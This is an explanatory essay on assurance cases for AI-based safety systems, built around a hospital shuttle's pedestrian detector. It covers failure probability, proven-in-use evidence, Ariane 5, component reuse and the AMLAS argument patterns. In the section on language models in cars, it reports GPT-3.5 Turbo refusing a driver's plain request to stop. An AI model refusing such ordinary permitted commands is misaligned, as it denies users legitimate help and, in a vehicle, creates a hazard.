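# Justifying that AI systems are dependable: reused evidence, argument patterns, probabilistic arguments and their limits

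## What it means to justify dependability, and why learned components make it harder

A system is dependable if people can justifiably rely on it. Dependability covers safety (the system does no serious harm to people or its surroundings), reliability (it keeps doing its job correctly) and security (outsiders cannot make it misbehave). Engineers who build flight controls, railway signalling or reactor protection must make the system dependable and also give other people good reasons to believe that it is. The methods for giving those reasons were developed for systems in which somebody had written down how every part was supposed to work. Many systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written design, and the old methods cannot be applied to these components unchanged.

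The running example is an imaginary shuttle bus that carries passengers around a hospital campus at up to 4 metres per second, about 14 kilometres an hour. A camera feeds a neural network, trained on labelled street images, which reports whether a pedestrian is in the shuttle's path. When the network reports one, a short conventional program applies the brakes.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives two definitions of dependability. The older one, which stresses justification, is the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. The alternative is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A dependable system can therefore still fail, but somebody has to decide what rate of failure is acceptable, and the justification has to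 show that the system does not exceed it.

The same paper distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. Suppose the shuttle's training images included very few wheelchair users. That gap is a fault, and it lies dormant until a wheelchair user crosses the road. If the network then outputs "no pedestrian", that output is an error. If the shuttle does not brake, that is a failure. An error does not always lead to a failure, because the network may detect the pedestrian in the next camera frame while the shuttle still has time to brake.

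Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification described the job badly. This second kind of failure matters for the shuttle because nobody has a complete written account of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Harm can also occur when no component is faulty. For example, a shuttle that correctly brakes hard for a pedestrian can throw a standing passenger to the floor.

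### Claims, argument and evidence

Engineers usually set out the justification as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, they call it a safety case. The case starts from a top claim, for example, that the shuttle stops for pedestrians on the campus route, with fewer than one miss in a thousand encounters. A real operator would want a much lower rate, but this one keeps the arithmetic easy. The argument breaks the top claim into smaller ones: the detector reports pedestrians in the path from at least 10 metres away, the brakes stop the shuttle within 10 metres of a report, and both of these hold in all conditions that occur on the campus. Each smaller claim rests on further claims or on evidence such as detection tests, brake measurements and a survey of the site.

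Two graphical notations are widely used. The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains its definition. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals, and parallelograms hold strategies, which describe how lower goals support a higher one. Circles hold solutions, which point to evidence, and other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. One type of arrow marks support and another marks context. No goal may support itself, even indirectly.

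Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a London safety consultancy. Its diagrams link claims to evidence through argument nodes, which can have long text attached. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds CAE and GSN similar apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows. He sees a larger difference in method, with CAE users putting more effort into justifying each step and GSN users into the structure of the whole argument. Neither notation makes an argument good, and SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

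### What makes a justification sound

An argument justifies dependability only if its conclusion follows from its premises and those premises are true of the specific system in its specific use. Rushby takes this test from logic, where an argument that meets the first condition is valid and one that meets both is sound.

The safety argument for the shuttle can fail because its reasoning is bad or because a premise is false. Suppose the detector reports every pedestrian who is in the path at 10 metres or more, and the brakes stop the shuttle within 10 metres. Even if both premises are true, the shuttle can still hit someone who steps out from behind a parked van 3 metres ahead, so concluding that it never hits anyone is bad reasoning. Now suppose the engineers repair the reasoning, but the team collected all its test images in summer daylight, and the detector misses people at dusk in November.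 The reasoning is now good, but the premise about the detector is false. Software can find many mistakes of logic, but as Rushby points out, only human judgement can settle whether a premise is true of the world.

The words "in this use" matter because safety depends on what surrounds a system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that, for this reason, the American aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. By the same reasoning, a detector might have a sound case on the campus but not on a faster road with buses and cyclists, even if its weights are identical.

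In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess an assurance case from four angles: logical soundness, probability, deliberate challenge and the risks that remain. Probability matters because an assessor is hardly ever certain that the premises are true.

### Failure probability and confidence

These arguments involve two probabilities that people often confuse. The failure probability per demand is the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from real use. Confidence is the assessor's probability that a claim about the system is true.

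*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an example that fits the shuttle well. In it, a system handles 4,602 test demands without a failure. An assessor who began by treating every possible failure probability as equally likely can then be 99% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in a thousand. Under that assumption, after n demands without a failure, the chance that the true value exceeds p is (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, which is just under 0.01 when p = 0.001 and n = 4,602. More failure-free demands would raise the assessor's confidence without making the shuttle any safer.

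In this example, Bishop and colleagues also assume that the person or program judging the tests never mistakes a failure for a success, and that each kind of demand occurs as often in testing as in service. An assessor who doubts either assumption should have less than 99% confidence.

The remaining 1% of doubt can greatly raise the chance of failure an assessor must allow for. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out the worst case for an assessor whose only belief, held with doubt x, is that the failure probability is below y. If the belief is wrong, the system might, as far as this assessor knows, fail every time. The overall chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most x + y − xy. For y = 0.001 and x = 0.01, this is about 0.011, eleven times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. An assessor who reached 99% confidence by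 reading documents cannot rule out such extreme possibilities, as test results like those above would.

The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s depended on this distinction. The plant's safety case originally required the software in the main protection system to fail on no more than one demand in ten thousand. As Bishop and colleagues recount, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in a thousand would be sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later statistical testing supported it.

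### The classical route

Evidence from testing alone cannot reach the failure rates that the most critical systems need, so engineers have long relied on understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby set out the traditional process in eight steps, here filled in for the shuttle:

1. Engineers describe the environment: campus roads, people on foot and in wheelchairs, the weather, the ways in which the camera can fail.
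2. They state what the system is to do, as an effect on that environment: move passengers between stops.
3. They look for hazards, circumstances in which the environment and the function together could lead to harm. A person steps into the road in front of the moving shuttle.
4. They write safety requirements, including tolerable failure rates: stop for any pedestrian who is in the path at 10 metres or more.
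5. They validate those requirements, which means checking that they deal with every hazard. The person behind the parked van slips through, so the engineers go back and add a lower speed limit beside parked vehicles.
6. They specify how the system will work: camera, detector, brake program and the timing between them.
7. They build it, and verify that the specification and the finished system satisfy the safety requirements.
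8. They assemble the assurance case.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides verification into three parts. Engineers show that the specification meets the requirements (intent), that the implementation meets the specification (correctness), and that any part of the implementation not derived from the requirements does no unacceptable harm (innocuity).

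The shuttle's brakes show why this is useful. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes bite and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is vt + v²/2a. If the delay is half a second and the deceleration is 2 metres per second squared, the shuttle stops from 4 metres per second in 6 metres, within the 10 that the requirement allows. From 2 metres per second it stops in 2 metres, short of the person 3 metres ahead. An engineer can read the brake program line by line and confirm that it commands full braking whenever a report arrives. The formula then covers every speed up to the limit, including speeds that nobody tried on the test track. Its inputs still need evidence, because wet leaves, for example, reduce a.

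Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, although the industry mostly uses code review, static analysis (automatic inspection of program code) and testing, and does very little formal proof. They trace accidents instead to step 5 and the steps that feed it. Their example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the manufacturer had not dealt with the consequences of a fault in a single sensor.

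### What training takes away

With a learned component, engineers can still carry out most of the shuttle's process. They can describe the campus, find hazards and write requirements, because the job is narrow and familiar. But verification breaks down at steps 6 and 7, because they no longer have a design to reason about.

Showing intent would require a specification of the detector from which the requirement follows, which means defining "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. No such definition exists, which is why developers train a network instead. Showing correctness also helps little, because an engineer can verify that the code multiplies and adds numbers as written without learning whether the detector finds people in wheelchairs. That depends on millions of weights set by training rather than by a person. Bloomfield and Rushby say developers are left with the hope that a network that works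 on its training examples will work on all similar ones, and they know of no strong method that guarantees this.

Researchers have tried to restore the missing step. Some prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an image will not flip the detector's output. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby object that such proofs so far cover only fairly simple networks, much simpler than a self-driving car's object detector. Their second objection, that robustness is the wrong property, seems more serious. A detector can be wrong about an image of a person and wrong in the same way about every slightly altered version of it. Other researchers link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this progress but judge it to be some way from the understanding that assurance needs. They call proposals for AI with formal safety guarantees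 speculative. They are committed to a rival approach and invite others to make the case for assuring the learned component itself, but their objection to robustness proofs does not depend on which approach one prefers.

A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows what can happen when this step is missing. An Uber self-driving car struck a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, a laser-based sensor, then classified her as "other", as a vehicle, as a bicycle, as unknown and as a bicycle again, and the car's software never established a path for her. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the car combined its sensors in a particularly poor way and that developers now have better methods. They add that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those methods either.

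Designers can sometimes avoid the problem, for example by running a shuttle on its own fenced track, where it would not need a sophisticated detector. The campus shuttle shares its road with people, so the claim about its detector needs support from somewhere other than the design, and engineers disagree about where to find it. Some favour building from components that an assessor has already accepted and reusing the evidence that came with them. Others favour argument patterns, which are templates of claims with slots for the particular system, so that each team does not have to invent its reasoning from scratch. Those who take a statistical approach infer the detector's failure probability from tests and from its record in operation, without asking how it works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to base the claim on guards, which are separate, simpler components that check the detector's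 output while the shuttle is running and intervene when a check fails.

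## The case for reusing certified components and past evidence

The hospital will buy the microprocessor and operating system for its shuttle rather than develop its own. It will choose parts that other people have already built, examined and used, and it would like the reasons for trusting those parts to come with them. A certified component is a part that an assessor has accepted against a standard, under stated assumptions about its use. Engineers who favour reuse argue that a system built mostly from certified components starts with evidence that no new design can have.

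Some of that evidence comes from repeated validation. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an engineering blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, points out that a part designed into ten products has been checked by ten validation teams and has met a wider mix of inputs than one product would supply. Other evidence comes from time in service, which a new program lacks however carefully it has been reviewed. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, describes a company that wanted to put its software into new American nuclear reactors, arguing that it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

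Reuse also saves money. Before 2004, a supplier of aircraft software had to repeat its certification work for each new system, or go back to an earlier approval and argue that the old data still applied. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular from the American aviation regulator, created a way to reuse accepted evidence from one company's project in another's. The first project to use a component this way will probably cost more than usual, and the savings come later.

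### Components built for reuse

A supplier who does not know which vehicle a part will go into cannot show that the part is safe there. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles, addresses this with the "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes safety requirements and surroundings for the part, develops it to suit them, and records the assumptions. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle, must then confirm that the assumptions hold. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a safety document from the chip maker Microchip, makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption of use.

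In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues propose writing each assumption and the promise that depends on it as a contract. A strong contract must hold in every setting where the part is used, and a weak one only in some. The maker of the shuttle's brake unit might offer a strong contract that the unit responds within half a second if its supply voltage stays in range. A weak contract might promise a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared if the vehicle weighs under 3 tonnes and the road is dry. If wet leaves cover the road, the response-time promise still applies but the deceleration promise does not. The brakes might still work well enough, but the hospital would need its own evidence of that.

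The FAA's scheme follows the same logic in more detail. For each objective in the aviation software standard, the developer states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes, and what work remains for the integrator. If the developer assumed a particular compiler setting and the integrator changes it, the credit that depended on that setting no longer applies. The FAA issues an acceptance letter only after it has approved a real product containing the component. Later projects can use the component without another FAA review of its data, as long as it is unchanged and used within its stated limits, and no new concern comes up.

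Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that an integrator can take credit for the developer's work without seeing it. The stated assumptions are therefore very important, since they may be most of the information the integrator has. Under the circular, acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. The integrator must also do several jobs that the developer usually cannot, including analyzing timing and memory use and testing the software on the actual hardware.

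The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a looser kind of reuse, in which a manufacturer relies on an earlier decision about a different product. The manufacturer must show that its medical device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise a new kind of safety question, and data must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective. Most AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised reached the market this way.

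For a learned component, this comparison lets a manufacturer reuse a definition of the task, a list of known hazards and often a test method, but not an error rate. Two networks that detect bleeding in brain scans can have the same purpose but miss different patients, so the second manufacturer still needs its own test results.

### Proven in use

A component that was not developed to the relevant standard may still have years of good service. An argument that relies on this record is called proven in use. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 both accept such arguments, although *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes them as a way to bypass the normal development process only in exceptional cases.

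The hours these standards require are calculated on the assumption that a part fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). An assessor who wants confidence C that the true rate is no higher than λ needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 1 − C, which gives T = −ln(1 − C)/λ.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. For SIL 2 in continuous operation, its table uses a rate of one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Analog Devices calculates that demonstrating this rate takes 30 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence, or 46 million for 99%. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which reduces the total to 12 million hours for the same rate. Its highest level, ASIL D, sets a limit of one failure in a billion hours, which by the same formula takes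 about 1.2 billion hours to demonstrate.

A carmaker with a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, collects 1.2 billion hours in a little over three years. One shuttle running ten hours a day would need nearly 3,300 years to collect 12 million hours. In practice, the hospital can only use a proven-in-use argument based on hours that somebody else's fleet has already driven.

Some standards call for much less. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) notes that the railway standard EN 50129 recommends one million hours of operation and at least two years' experience for its two highest levels, without explaining the figure. At 95% confidence, a million failure-free hours shows only that the failure rate is below about three per million hours. That limit is thirty times the rate in the SIL 2 calculation, so the record could be only a small part of a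 case at those levels.

The formula also needs a constant failure rate. A program does the same thing every time it receives the same sequence of inputs, but Schäbe and Braband explain that its failures look random because the outside world triggers its faults at unpredictable moments. If the triggers are rare, independent and equally likely from one month to the next, the overall failure rate is roughly constant. They derive from this that the earlier environment must be stable and typical of the new one, and that somebody must record every failure and every hour of use. The component must also stay the same, and one with a bug fixed usually counts as a different component.

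An accident-free record can be misleading, as the Therac-25 shows. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. Months of safe treatment by beginners were therefore weak evidence that the machine would be safe once the staff became skilled. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without incident by the day before the first overdose, far less than IEC 61508 would require even at SIL 1.

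Field records also have more ordinary gaps that make a part look more reliable than it is. Analog Devices lists units counted as operating while they sat in storage, failures that a backup concealed, and glitches that users dismissed and never reported.

### Off-the-shelf software

Engineers have used software of unknown origin in critical systems because they could not do without it. Nearly every program depends on a compiler and an operating system, whose developers often had no safety standard in mind. Ladkin (2016), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, quotes the annex of IEC 61508 that gives initial guidelines for judging existing software from operating experience. The annex describes the approach as particularly suitable for operating systems, library modules and compilers. This is sensible, within limits, because such software does the same general job for very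 many users.

The data are harder to find than the annex suggests. In an earlier paper with the same title, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) call the annex's guidance sparse and sometimes misleading. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, reports that most people discussing the standard thought it implausible that companies would have enough good data even for SIL 2.

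ISO 26262 lets an integrator qualify an existing component for a new role, even if its makers didn't follow the standard or intend it for reuse. Few assurance cases that include off-the-shelf software can rely on its service record alone. Tests of the finished system should also expose the software's obvious errors, and designers can add a guard to limit the harm it could do.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, traced the failure to a unit that engineers had reused, almost unchanged, from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

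The unit measured the rocket's position and movement. One of its functions aligned its sensors before lift-off, and on Ariane 4 this function kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had designed it this way more than ten years earlier so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need this feature, but the team kept it. The Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

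The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The original engineers had found seven variables that could cause an error in such conversions. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%, and left three unprotected because they judged them to be physically limited or to have a large safety margin. This was true of the velocity value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the value exceeded the 16-bit limit.

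The unit treated the error as a hardware fault and shut itself down. The backup had done the same a fraction of a second earlier, because it ran identical software. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

No number of Ariane 4 flights would have revealed this fault, because the Ariane 4 trajectory could not produce a large enough value. Even a flight record that met every numerical target in IEC 61508 would not have revealed it. The fault depended on the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. They had also decided in 1992 to replace the real units with simulated ones in the full-system tests. The Board accepted the technical reasons for that decision but saw a definite risk in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation.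 A ground test that fed the unit simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the failure.

Furniss reported in *Flight International* that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million. The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), includes among them a better exchange of information between equipment suppliers and system engineers. Suppliers would explain how their units behave, including when they fail, and engineers would tell suppliers how the rocket would use those units in flight.

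### What can be reused in an AI system

Much of the shuttle is conventional, and the hospital can reuse evidence about those parts in the usual way. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and its conventional parts, including ordinary code that prepares data for a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, covers the trained model.

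Evidence about the computer cannot replace evidence about the trained model. Suppose someone replaced the shuttle's detector with a network of the same size that was trained to recognise dogs. The certificates for the chip, the operating system and the compiler would remain valid, and the whole platform would work as certified, but the shuttle would drive into people. The platform's evidence is the same for both detectors, so it cannot show which one is good. The hospital still needs this evidence, because a good detector on a faulty chip is also dangerous.

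Datasets can be worth reusing, since labelling thousands of street images is slow and expensive. But each dataset comes from particular places, cameras and seasons. Skoglund and colleagues ask for training data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and for monitoring in service to check that the assumptions behind them still hold. Reused test images also need to be checked against the detector's training data, because a good score shows very little if the supplier trained the detector on the same images.

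A supplier's pre-trained model is the most tempting component to reuse, but a model such as a pedestrian detector lacks the specification that comes with an ordinary element out of context. The integrator therefore cannot compare its assumptions with the new vehicle one by one. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) pointed out early that the standard's process depends on such a specification. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW justified its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, explains why even a precise requirement would not be enough. No current perception system can be guaranteed to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre. Enough testing will always reveal another error, and ISO 26262 expects engineers to fix every error they find.

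A supplier can still make a useful promise about a detector, but the promise has to be about a rate, such as at most one miss in a thousand encounters with people like those in a described set of images. The integrator then has to show that the people on the campus resemble those in the images, which is much harder than confirming a supply voltage.

The proven-in-use argument is also hard to apply to learned components. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the standards require exactly the same compiled software and the same chip throughout a long record of use, a year or more under IEC 61508. A supplier who retrains the model every month would have to stop, and give up the improvements, to build up such a record.

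### Language models in cars

The gap between supplier and integrator is widest when the supplier's model is general-purpose. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines proposals to let large language models turn a driver's spoken requests into control commands. It separates upstream assurance of the general model from downstream assurance of its use in a particular vehicle.

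The upstream evidence covers how the developer chose the data, trained the model and tested it for harmful behaviour. A carmaker that buys access to a closed model controls none of this and sees little of it. Its own case must explain why it selected this model, how the model performs in the vehicle, what limits are placed on it, and whether it responds in time. Feakins and colleagues find the available solutions incomplete for both the model's behaviour and its speed. They also leave open what obligations model developers and safety engineers have to each other, so a carmaker would have to settle these by contract.

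They then tested four models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes speech, passes the text to a language model and runs the driving script the model selects. Each model received 30 spoken commands. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request, while the other three selected a script to stop the car. A developer may train a chatbot to refuse doubtful requests for safety, but in a moving car such a refusal is a hazard.

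Another failure involved two components together, so neither supplier could have found it by testing only its own product. The driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but the speech recogniser returned no text, and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a change to the left lane.

Speed was also a problem. The fastest configuration averaged 1.8 seconds from speech to command, and even the hospital shuttle would travel 7 metres in that time. The slowest, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, once took 105 seconds.

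Thirty commands are too few to estimate how often such failures occur, and Feakins and colleagues claim only to show that they can occur. The models agreed with a simple keyword rule between 57% and 70% of the time, but these figures are poor measures of accuracy because the rule itself answered "Please speed up" with a lane change. Newer models may well respond faster and refuse less, but a carmaker would still have to test its chosen model in its own vehicle.

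### The shuttle's detector

Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a pedestrian detector that delivery vans have carried for two years, with many hours of use and no reported failures. The log may leave out some misses, because the vans had human drivers who could brake when the detector missed someone. Hours are also the wrong unit, because the hospital's claim is about misses per encounter, and a van can drive on a motorway all day without meeting a pedestrian. And the vans will have met few people in wheelchairs or on crutches, who are common on a hospital campus.

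The offer still has value. The hospital can reuse the evidence for the chip and the operating system, the records of how the supplier collected its training images, and the supplier's list of known weaknesses, which shows where to test first. Before it relies on anything more, its engineers should work through the following checks:

1. Confirm that the weights, compiled code, chip and camera are the same ones that earned the evidence.
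2. Write down every assumption behind the evidence, including those that the supplier never stated, and check each against the campus.
3. Compare how often each kind of situation occurs in the old use and the new one. Both may include wheelchair users, but in very different numbers.
4. Find any function that the shuttle does not need, and either switch it off or test what it does on the campus.
5. Ask how anyone would have noticed a failure in earlier service. If a driver or a backup could have hidden it, "no reported failures" is weak evidence.
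6. Count past experience in the units of the claim, which here means encounters with pedestrians.
7. Keep evidence about the platform apart from evidence about what the network learned, and make sure there is enough of each.
8. Test the assembled shuttle, with its real camera, detector and brakes, on its real route.
9. Agree in writing on what the supplier must disclose, who reports problems to whom, and what happens to the evidence when the supplier changes the model.

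## The case for standard argument patterns

The hospital can reuse the reasoning that a good safety case needs, even though it cannot reuse another operator's error rate for its pedestrian detector. Anyone who argues that a trained detector is safe has to show that the requirements make sense, that the images resemble the place where the detector will be used, and that the network still works on the vehicle's own computer. An argument pattern sets out these claims once so that many teams can use them. Engineers who favour patterns argue that they save effort, spread good practice and help reviewers see what a case has left out.

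### Where patterns came from

Tim Kelly developed the idea of standard argument patterns in the 1990s at the University of York, in a research centre linked to Rolls-Royce. In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid observe that engineers kept arguing in the same ways, especially when they worked in the same field, although each system has its own evidence and safety objectives.

Copying an old argument by hand, like reusing an old component, is risky because it may depend on something the new system lacks. The safety case for a minibus might rely on a driver who takes over when a sensor fails, but a driverless shuttle has nobody to do that. Software designers had already found a more careful way to reuse ideas. Their published "design patterns" describe a general solution to a recurring problem without the details of any one program. *Safety Case Construction and Reuse* (Kelly and McDermid,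 1997) cites the standard book on design patterns and applies the same approach to safety arguments. Kelly also compiled a catalogue of patterns he found in existing safety cases.

### What a pattern contains

Most patterns use the boxes and arrows of Goal Structuring Notation, with curly brackets marking blanks in the text. The top claim of one York pattern reads "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment", where ML stands for machine learning. The hospital's engineers would fill in the blank with "the pedestrian detector". A small triangle marks a box that still has a blank, and a hollow diamond marks a claim that still needs support. A finished safety case should contain neither symbol.

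*A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the other symbols. One shows that part of the pattern repeats, so a team with six safety requirements writes six claims. Another marks an optional part. A solid diamond marks a choice, such as whether to support a claim with tests or with a mathematical proof.

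The context boxes around the York claim describe the system, the component and the operating environment, and list the requirements. An assumption next to them states that somebody has already identified the right requirements. The hospital's team has to support this assumption by pointing to the hazard analysis, which belongs in the safety case for the whole shuttle.

Every pattern has conditions of use. The York patterns are mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not learn afterwards, so they would be the wrong choice for a detector that retrains itself every night.

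In *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns*, Denney and Pai (2013) objected that patterns were informal descriptions, which software could not fill in or combine automatically. They defined a pattern mathematically as a set of boxes joined by links, where one link can run from a claim to several supporting boxes. Labels give the type, text and slots of each box, and show how many copies a team may make and how many alternatives it may choose at each link. With this definition, a program can fill in a pattern from a table of facts about the system.

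### AMLAS

York's method for machine learning is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) points out that a pattern gives the claims a team must support, but not the evidence it needs or the work that would produce it. AMLAS therefore attaches a process to its patterns. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out 17 activities in six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises the last stage and brings the total to 18. The table follows the 2025 version.

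| Stage | Main claim | Evidence the team produces | Link to other stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment | Descriptions of system, environment and component; list of requirements | Splits the claim into development (stage 2) and deployment (stage 6) |
| 2. Safety requirements | The trained model satisfies those requirements | Measurable versions of the requirements; results of expert review or simulation | Determines what the data must cover (stage 3) and what testers must check (stage 5) |
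| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Data requirements and reasons for them; three datasets; a log of how the team made them; checks on the result | Supplies two datasets to stage 4 and one to stage 5 |
| 4. Model learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Development log; internal test results | Passes one chosen model to stage 5 |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each measurable requirement on inputs that its developers never saw | Test results; any formal proofs; a record of the testers' independence | Supports the claims left open in stage 2 |
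| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold once the component is in the system | Log of assumptions; check of the hardware and software; integration test results | Completes the claim from stage 1 |

Teams rarely go through the stages only once. If the verification tests fail in fog, for example, the team may have to collect more images, or go back further and change the requirements.

### A stop-sign detector, stage by stage

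Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary self-driving car that must find stop signs in camera images. The figures in this example were not measured, but they show how much reasoning goes into each slot.

In the scoping stage, the team decides how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It then estimates how many signs the car will pass in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the car has several opportunities to notice it. From that chance, the frame rate, the car's top speed and its worst-case braking, the team works out that the detector must find a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres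 of its true position.

These numbers are hard to interpret without the context boxes. At ten frames a second, a false-report rate of 1% would produce one false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The requirement is safe only if the rest of the car ignores isolated reports, which a reviewer can check in the system description.

The requirements stage turns these into criteria that developers can test on a set of images. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the detector finds more of the real signs and raises fewer false alarms. A detection is correct only if its box overlaps the sign's true box closely enough. They require the detector to maintain a score of at least 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and objects in front of it.

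A detector that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm would score about 0.90 and pass the 0.90 threshold, but it would miss 10% of the signs, twice what the scoping stage allowed. Paterson and colleagues say that the team must show that the threshold is strict enough for all three of the original requirements. The pattern has a separate claim for this, that the measurable requirements are a valid version of the original ones. A reviewer who doubts the threshold can therefore go straight to that claim and ask for the evidence.

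The data stage has claims about four properties:

- Relevant data resemble what the component will meet in service. In the example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not have.
- Complete data cover the conditions in the requirements. The six features and their levels make 1,728 combinations, although some of these will never occur. The team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.
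- Accurate data have correct labels, which can matter more than the choice of network. Hawkins and colleagues cite an eye-disease model whose errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.
- Balanced data contain enough examples of each kind that matters. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%).

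The team divides its data into three sets. Developers train the network on one and check their progress on another, but they never see the third, which is for verification.

In the learning stage, the developers choose YOLO, a well-known type of network, and start from weights that an autonomous truck has already used. They record their reasons for both decisions in the development log. Training involves chance, so they produce many networks that pass the internal tests and select the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.

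A separate team then tries to make the chosen network fail on realistic but difficult images, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the developers must not see these images, because they could adjust the network until it passed on them, and it would still fail on others like them. The testers must check each requirement by testing, formal proof or both.

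In the example, testers represent fog as a change to the image with a certain strength, and prove that any fog weaker than a given level leaves the network's answer unchanged. In an illustrative graph, the score falls below 0.90 once the strength passes 0.5, so the team must also show that the car will not normally meet thicker fog. A proof about fog is more useful than one about arbitrary small changes to pixels, because drivers actually encounter fog. But it covers only the images in the verification set and, like other robustness proofs, is not yet feasible for many large networks.

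In the last stage, the team reruns the verification tests on the car's own hardware. The car's computer needs a lighter version of the software library that the developers used, and this version stores the network's weights less precisely. The network in the car therefore differs slightly from the one that passed the tests, and the team needs to find out whether the loss of precision matters.

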